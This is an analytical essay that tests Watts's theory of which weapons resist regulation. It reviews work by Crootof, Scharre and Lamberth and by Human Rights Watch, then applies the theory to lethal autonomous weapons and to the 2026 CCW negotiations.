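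Explanations based on a weapon's effectiveness are especially prone to hindsight. Watts suggests that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect their military weakness as much as their cruelty. But states first banned gas shells in 1899, before armies had widely fielded them, and the United States refused to join partly because nobody yet knew what they could do. Experts still disagree about how useful gas is, and Crootof says it has proved useful in many situations. A weapon's ineffectiveness cannot explain why states gave it up if the main evidence that it was ineffective is that they gave it up. A fair test would use what armed forces believed about the weapon before negotiations began.

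Watts also concedes that a weapon may resist a ban and still tolerate limits on its use, as incendiaries did. This makes the theory more realistic, but anyone using it to make a forecast has to specify which kind of rule they mean, and whether "tolerate" means that states will sign the rule or obey it in a war. States accepted the gas declaration of 1899, for example, but both sides used gas on a huge scale in the First World War.

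### What Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth add

Crootof asked a narrower question in the same year. She wanted to know what makes a ban succeed, by which she meant that states adopt it and that it actually limits use of the weapon. She found eight conditions that seem to help:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It is indiscriminate by nature.
- It is ineffective.
- States have other means of achieving the same military goal.
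- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules already cover the weapon or a similar one.
- The public and campaign groups are concerned.
- Enough states are committed to the ban, including those that make or use the weapon.

Like Watts, Crootof assigns no weights to her conditions, and the last one comes close to restating that a ban succeeded. She disagrees with him about the general principles. Campaigners say that almost every weapon causes needless suffering, and she thinks this argument does little by itself to make a ban more likely. Her most useful additions concern the rule rather than the weapon. For example, she thinks the ban on blinding lasers worked partly because it was narrow enough to leave other lasers alone. She is less convincing when she suggests that more states might have ratified the 1907 balloon declaration if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar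 nature". The 1899 declaration had also covered similar methods, and states had joined it, so the arrival of the aeroplane more likely explains why more states did not ratify the later one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) drew on both lists and grouped the factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and disruption. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can comply with it, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree. Control is most likely to work when both are high. States can therefore sincerely want to restrict a weapon and still fail to do so, as happened with the submarine.

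Scharre and Lamberth treat a weapon's disruptiveness as a reason states want control, whereas Watts treats it as a sign that control will fail. Both can be right, because a disruptive weapon alarms the powers it threatens and attracts their rivals. Britain declined to join the balloon ban in 1899 but supported its renewal in 1907, when it had begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its navy.

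The disagreement is sharper over partial limits. Watts thought states would often accept limits on using a weapon they would not ban. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances, because armies tend to extend the permitted uses. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked where the rules about merchant ships did not. That seems optimistic, since Britain had repeatedly proposed a complete ban and other states had refused. The two views are largely compatible, because partial limits are easier for states to agree on than complete bans but harder to keep.

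Scharre and Lamberth also give more weight to fear of retaliation than to legal form. Even the threat of gas has some military value, because it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slow them down and worsen their aim. Most states have given gas up anyway, partly because they expect an enemy to reply in kind. Germany did not use it in the Second World War against powers that could retaliate. Watts, however, called the general restraint in that war "still-unexplained".

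### Blinding lasers and the case for acting early

Campaigners draw a more hopeful lesson from this history. In *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum for CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch presents the blinding-laser ban as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. It argues that in both cases people found the weapon abhorrent, feared for civilians and disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Sweden, for instance, thought blinding lasers were already unlawful but wanted a specific rule to remove other states' doubts. Human Rights Watch also notes that the ban did not hold back other laser technology, as some governments had feared it would.

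Its best argument is about proliferation. The Red Cross committee's experts expected blinding lasers to be light and easy to transport, and the committee warned that they would cost no more than a rifle. The experts thought rich countries would be the only ones to have them for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. Watts's account of effectiveness leaves little room for such reasoning, because it focuses much more on what a weapon does for its owner than on what happens when the enemy has it too.

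Crootof thinks the ban on blinding lasers has little value as a precedent for autonomous weapons. States gave up very little, since they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy. They could also predict fairly well what a blinding laser would do. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it argues that this makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That may well be true, though on Watts's theory states are also less likely to give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

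Anyone who drafts a ban early also has to guess how the weapon will develop. The 1899 gas declaration covered only projectiles, and Germany exploited the gap by releasing gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban should be based on what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser protocol is, because technical details are likely to change.

Even an early rule that fails may have some value later. Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg presented a project at the University of Oxford that distinguishes between rules made before a weapon's first use, while it is new, and after long use. Rules made before first use can look much better after a century than after a decade. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 did not mention bullets that expand rather than explode, which Britain began making in the 1890s at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Critics argued that these bullets broke the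 spirit of the declaration. The Hague conference of 1899 banned them, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

The law on bombing developed more slowly. The original balloon ban expired, but in 1907 states prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". A commission of jurists drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923. States never adopted them, yet a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 Additional Protocol I finally set agreed rules for air attacks on land targets.

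These histories are a fair reason not to dismiss an early rule because it fails at first. They do not prove that the early rules caused the later ones, since states might have reached the same agreements without them. Some rules have also weakened. Watts reports that lawyers widely regard the 1868 ban as obsolete and that the ban on expanding bullets has acquired more and more exceptions. The law on bombing took 78 years to develop from the balloon declaration to Additional Protocol I, and in that time air forces destroyed cities in Europe and Asia.

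## What did Watts predict for autonomous weapons, and has it held?

Watts predicted in 2016 that states were unlikely, in the immediate future, to accept a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons or a specific treaty with meaningful ratification. Ten years later they have accepted neither. He did not define "the immediate future", but most readers would take it to mean less than a decade, so the forecast has held. At least one legal commentator expected otherwise, writing in 2017 that a treaty limiting or banning the weapons was likely within a few years.

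Watts's reasoning is harder to judge than his conclusion. According to the abstract of his article, autonomous weapons showed signs of both tolerance and resistance, and resistance prevailed, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness". Effectiveness is the only one of his six traits that the abstract names. Other scholars have since given autonomous weapons their own scores on all six.

### Doubtful usefulness as a reason to resist

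The reason Watts gave in 2016 seems to contradict his 2015 article. He wrote there that "minimally or questionably effective" weapons were often easy to regulate, but he later counted doubt about effectiveness as a reason to expect resistance.

One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish a weapon known to be of little use from one whose usefulness nobody knows, though this is an interpretation and Watts is not known to have written it. His 2015 example of an ineffective weapon was gas, which armies had tried on a huge scale in the First World War. He expected states to be just as willing to regulate other weapons that "can be proved" to offer little advantage. He also noticed that campaigners had begun to publish evidence of poor military performance, such as the high share of cluster bomblets that fail to explode. Nobody could compile such evidence about a weapon that armies had hardly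 used. A government loses little by waiting, but it may give up something decisive if it renounces an untested weapon. Watts remarked in 2015 that states seemed to have adopted a "wait and see" approach to new military technology.

The history only partly supports this reading. Uncertainty about gas shells helped keep the United States out of the 1899 ban, but other states signed it even though they knew no more about them.

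The reading also makes resistance very easy to predict. States would resist limits on any weapon that works or might work. They would readily accept limits only once they knew that a weapon worked badly, which they seldom know about a new one. Blinding lasers are only a partial exception, because governments could predict fairly well what the lasers would do.

### Scoring autonomous weapons on the six traits

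In 2020, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, who all taught law at West Point, assessed autonomous weapons against all six traits in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*. They concluded that attempts to regulate these weapons "may ultimately prove unsuccessful", though their scores on the individual traits were more mixed than that suggests.

| Trait | Their assessment of autonomous weapons | What it implies for regulation |
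|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Likely to react faster, aim better, operate without rest or a radio link, and spare their owner's troops | States that can build them will resist |
| Novelty | States have limited some new weapons and refused to limit others | Unclear |
| Deployment | Many states have supervised defensive systems, and some are developing offensive ones | Depends on the definition and on timing |
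| Medical compatibility | They would probably cause the same wounds as existing weapons | Nothing in favour of regulation |
| Disruptiveness | Small states and armed groups could gain power from them | States may accept rules on sale and transfer |
| Notoriety | Polls show that the public dislikes them | States may accept regulation |

The three authors reached Watts's conclusion about effectiveness for a different reason. He stressed that nobody knew how well the weapons would work, whereas they listed the advantages experts expected, while admitting that the technology was still speculative. The US government had also cited one of those advantages, more accurate targeting, in Geneva.

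They misread Watts on disruptiveness. They cited him for the claim that strong military powers have been willing to accept regulation of weapons that threaten their position. Watts treated disruptiveness as a sign that a weapon is resistant to regulation, because such powers almost never get a ban even when they want one, as Britain did on submarines.

Still, their argument about disruption has some force. They pointed out that in 2017 the Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, using modified commercial equipment. The example shows how fast an armed group can turn a civilian technology into a weapon, although it involves cheap drones rather than autonomous ones. Powerful states could well agree to keep autonomous weapons away from such groups. But a rule against selling or transferring the weapons would let those states keep their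 own, so supporting it would not suggest that they would accept a ban.

Reeves and colleagues had two reservations about using Watts's framework. The first was that most of his historical cases are attempts to ban a weapon completely, whereas they expected any agreement on autonomous weapons to be a set of rules. This is only partly fair, because Watts also covered rules about where armies may lay mines and how submarines must treat merchant ships. But he did not separately work out which traits make a state accept limits on use.

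Their second and more damaging reservation is that Watts studied one kind of weapon at a time, but "autonomous weapons" could include aircraft, missile defences and drones. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles, would score very differently on his traits from a drone that hunts individual people. Navies have relied on the Phalanx for decades, and it mostly shoots at other machines. The drone would be newer, less widely fielded and far more alarming to the public. A single score for both would hide the differences that are likely to decide which rules states accept.

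New law may regulate how force is used rather than a type of weapon. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer observes that most people who discuss such law have in mind a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons. Several of Watts's traits fit this duty badly, because they concern the wounds a weapon causes or its resemblance to earlier weapons. Effectiveness still matters, because a state that expects to gain speed by removing the human has a reason to refuse the duty.

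### How much the public minds

Notoriety is the trait that most favours the campaigners. Reeves and colleagues cite a poll that Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2018. Across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. In the United States, 52 per cent were opposed.

This opposition may be shallow. In a 2016 study that Reeves and colleagues also cite, Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons was low when he asked about them in the abstract, but rose when people understood that the weapons would protect American troops. Governments that want the weapons would make this argument in a war. The Ipsos poll also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has made armed drones familiar to everyone who follows the news. It is hard to guess which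 way that has moved opinion.

Landmines remain the best evidence that public revulsion can get a useful weapon banned. The campaign against autonomous weapons has comparable allies, including the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Pope Leo XIV. But the landmine campaigners won their treaty in a forum where China, Russia and the United States had no veto.

### From expert meetings to the 2026 conference

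The informal talks that began in 2014 gave way to a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met regularly since 2017. By 2020 the group had not agreed on whether the weapons needed any new law. According to Reeves and colleagues, at least 26 states wanted a preemptive ban at that point, while Britain, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States opposed one. The British and American governments held that existing law was sufficient. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

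Support for a treaty has grown since then. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons. The agreement was among experts and is not binding. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes the experts' report as heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

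The parties to the CCW then met for a week in November to decide what to do next. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States were opposed (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

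Løvold followed the text as it changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within one year.
- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate". Another sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
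- On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words as well as to "negotiate".
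- By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years.

Løvold campaigns for a treaty, and his account of who was to blame reflects that. But the news agencies' reports match his account on the main points. They also quote Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, who was more hopeful. She called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty.

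Opinion in the UN General Assembly is more one-sided, and no state has a veto there. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a resolution on these weapons. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not oblige states to give up any weapon, so a state can vote for one without committing to a ban. The roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules in Geneva are a better measure of support for a treaty.

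### What a mixed treaty would do

Most current proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Under the Campaign's version, a drone that searched for and attacked enemy soldiers by itself would be illegal because it targets people. The Harpy, which attacks radars, could remain legal if its users kept meaningful human control, for example by limiting where and how long it could search. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November conference, similarly said that the process should settle which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

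John Lewis had proposed going further in this direction in 2015. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* argues for regulation instead of a ban, modeled on the CCW's amended protocol on the use of landmines. Military powers would give up less under Lewis's approach than under the Campaign's, since they could keep every weapon they were building.

Watts doubted that states would accept a specific treaty on autonomous weapons, whether a complete ban or a mix of prohibitions and regulations. A mixed treaty would be a harder case for his theory, though, because its drafters could prohibit the weapons that armies value least and the public fears most, and leave the useful ones under lighter rules.

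### Evidence from current wars

If Watts expected resistance mainly because nobody knew how useful autonomous weapons were, recent wars should have begun to show how useful they are, but there is less evidence than the headlines suggest. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. An Associated Press report published by ABC News is more cautious, citing activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in select instances but that armed forces have not rolled them out widely.

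The difference probably comes from what each account includes. Many of the drones in these wars have human pilots. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke in November of autonomous technology on the battlefield "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase can cover software that suggests a target to an officer who decides whether to attack, which does not make a weapon autonomous in the usual sense.

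Deployment is therefore a somewhat stronger sign than it was in 2016 that autonomous weapons will resist regulation, but a weaker sign than it was for landmines. A preemptive ban is still possible in principle, because states have not yet widely fielded the weapons that most worry campaigners. On Watts's account, wider deployment should reduce the chances of a ban more than the chances of limits on use.

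The evidence on effectiveness is less clear. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons that rely on AI for targeting are unreliable in unfamiliar environments, which threatens their military value. The warning is plausible, because an enemy would try to create conditions that the designers did not foresee. Some of the uncertainty that Watts described in 2016 therefore remains. His theory depends more on what governments believe about the weapons than on how the weapons perform, and the behaviour of the main military powers suggests that they expect them to perform well. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. If combat convinces them that the weapons work, they will have a stronger reason to resist a ban than they had when they were unsure.

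### A ban and limits on use

Since 2014, states have not come close to a complete ban, and the Campaign that first demanded one now asks for something narrower.

States have also failed so far to agree on limits on use, at least binding ones. The dispute in November was as much about whether the rules would be binding as about what they would forbid. This supports the less noticed half of Watts's forecast, about specific regulation short of a ban. The drafts that referred to clarifying and codifying existing law came closer to the kind of agreement Watts thought states might accept instead of a ban. The final text leaves such an agreement possible but does not commit states to one.

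None of this is strong evidence for the six traits, because anyone could have predicted deadlock without examining autonomous weapons. They only needed to know that the United States had stayed out of several earlier weapons treaties and that the CCW works by consensus.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would be a better test of Watts's forecast, and Løvold argues that states serious about the problem now have to pursue one. If 100 states joined it and the main military powers stayed out, readers could disagree about whether the forecast had failed. Watts wrote in 2015 that persuading "militarily significant" states was an especially hard part of making weapons law, which suggests he would not call such a treaty meaningfully ratified.
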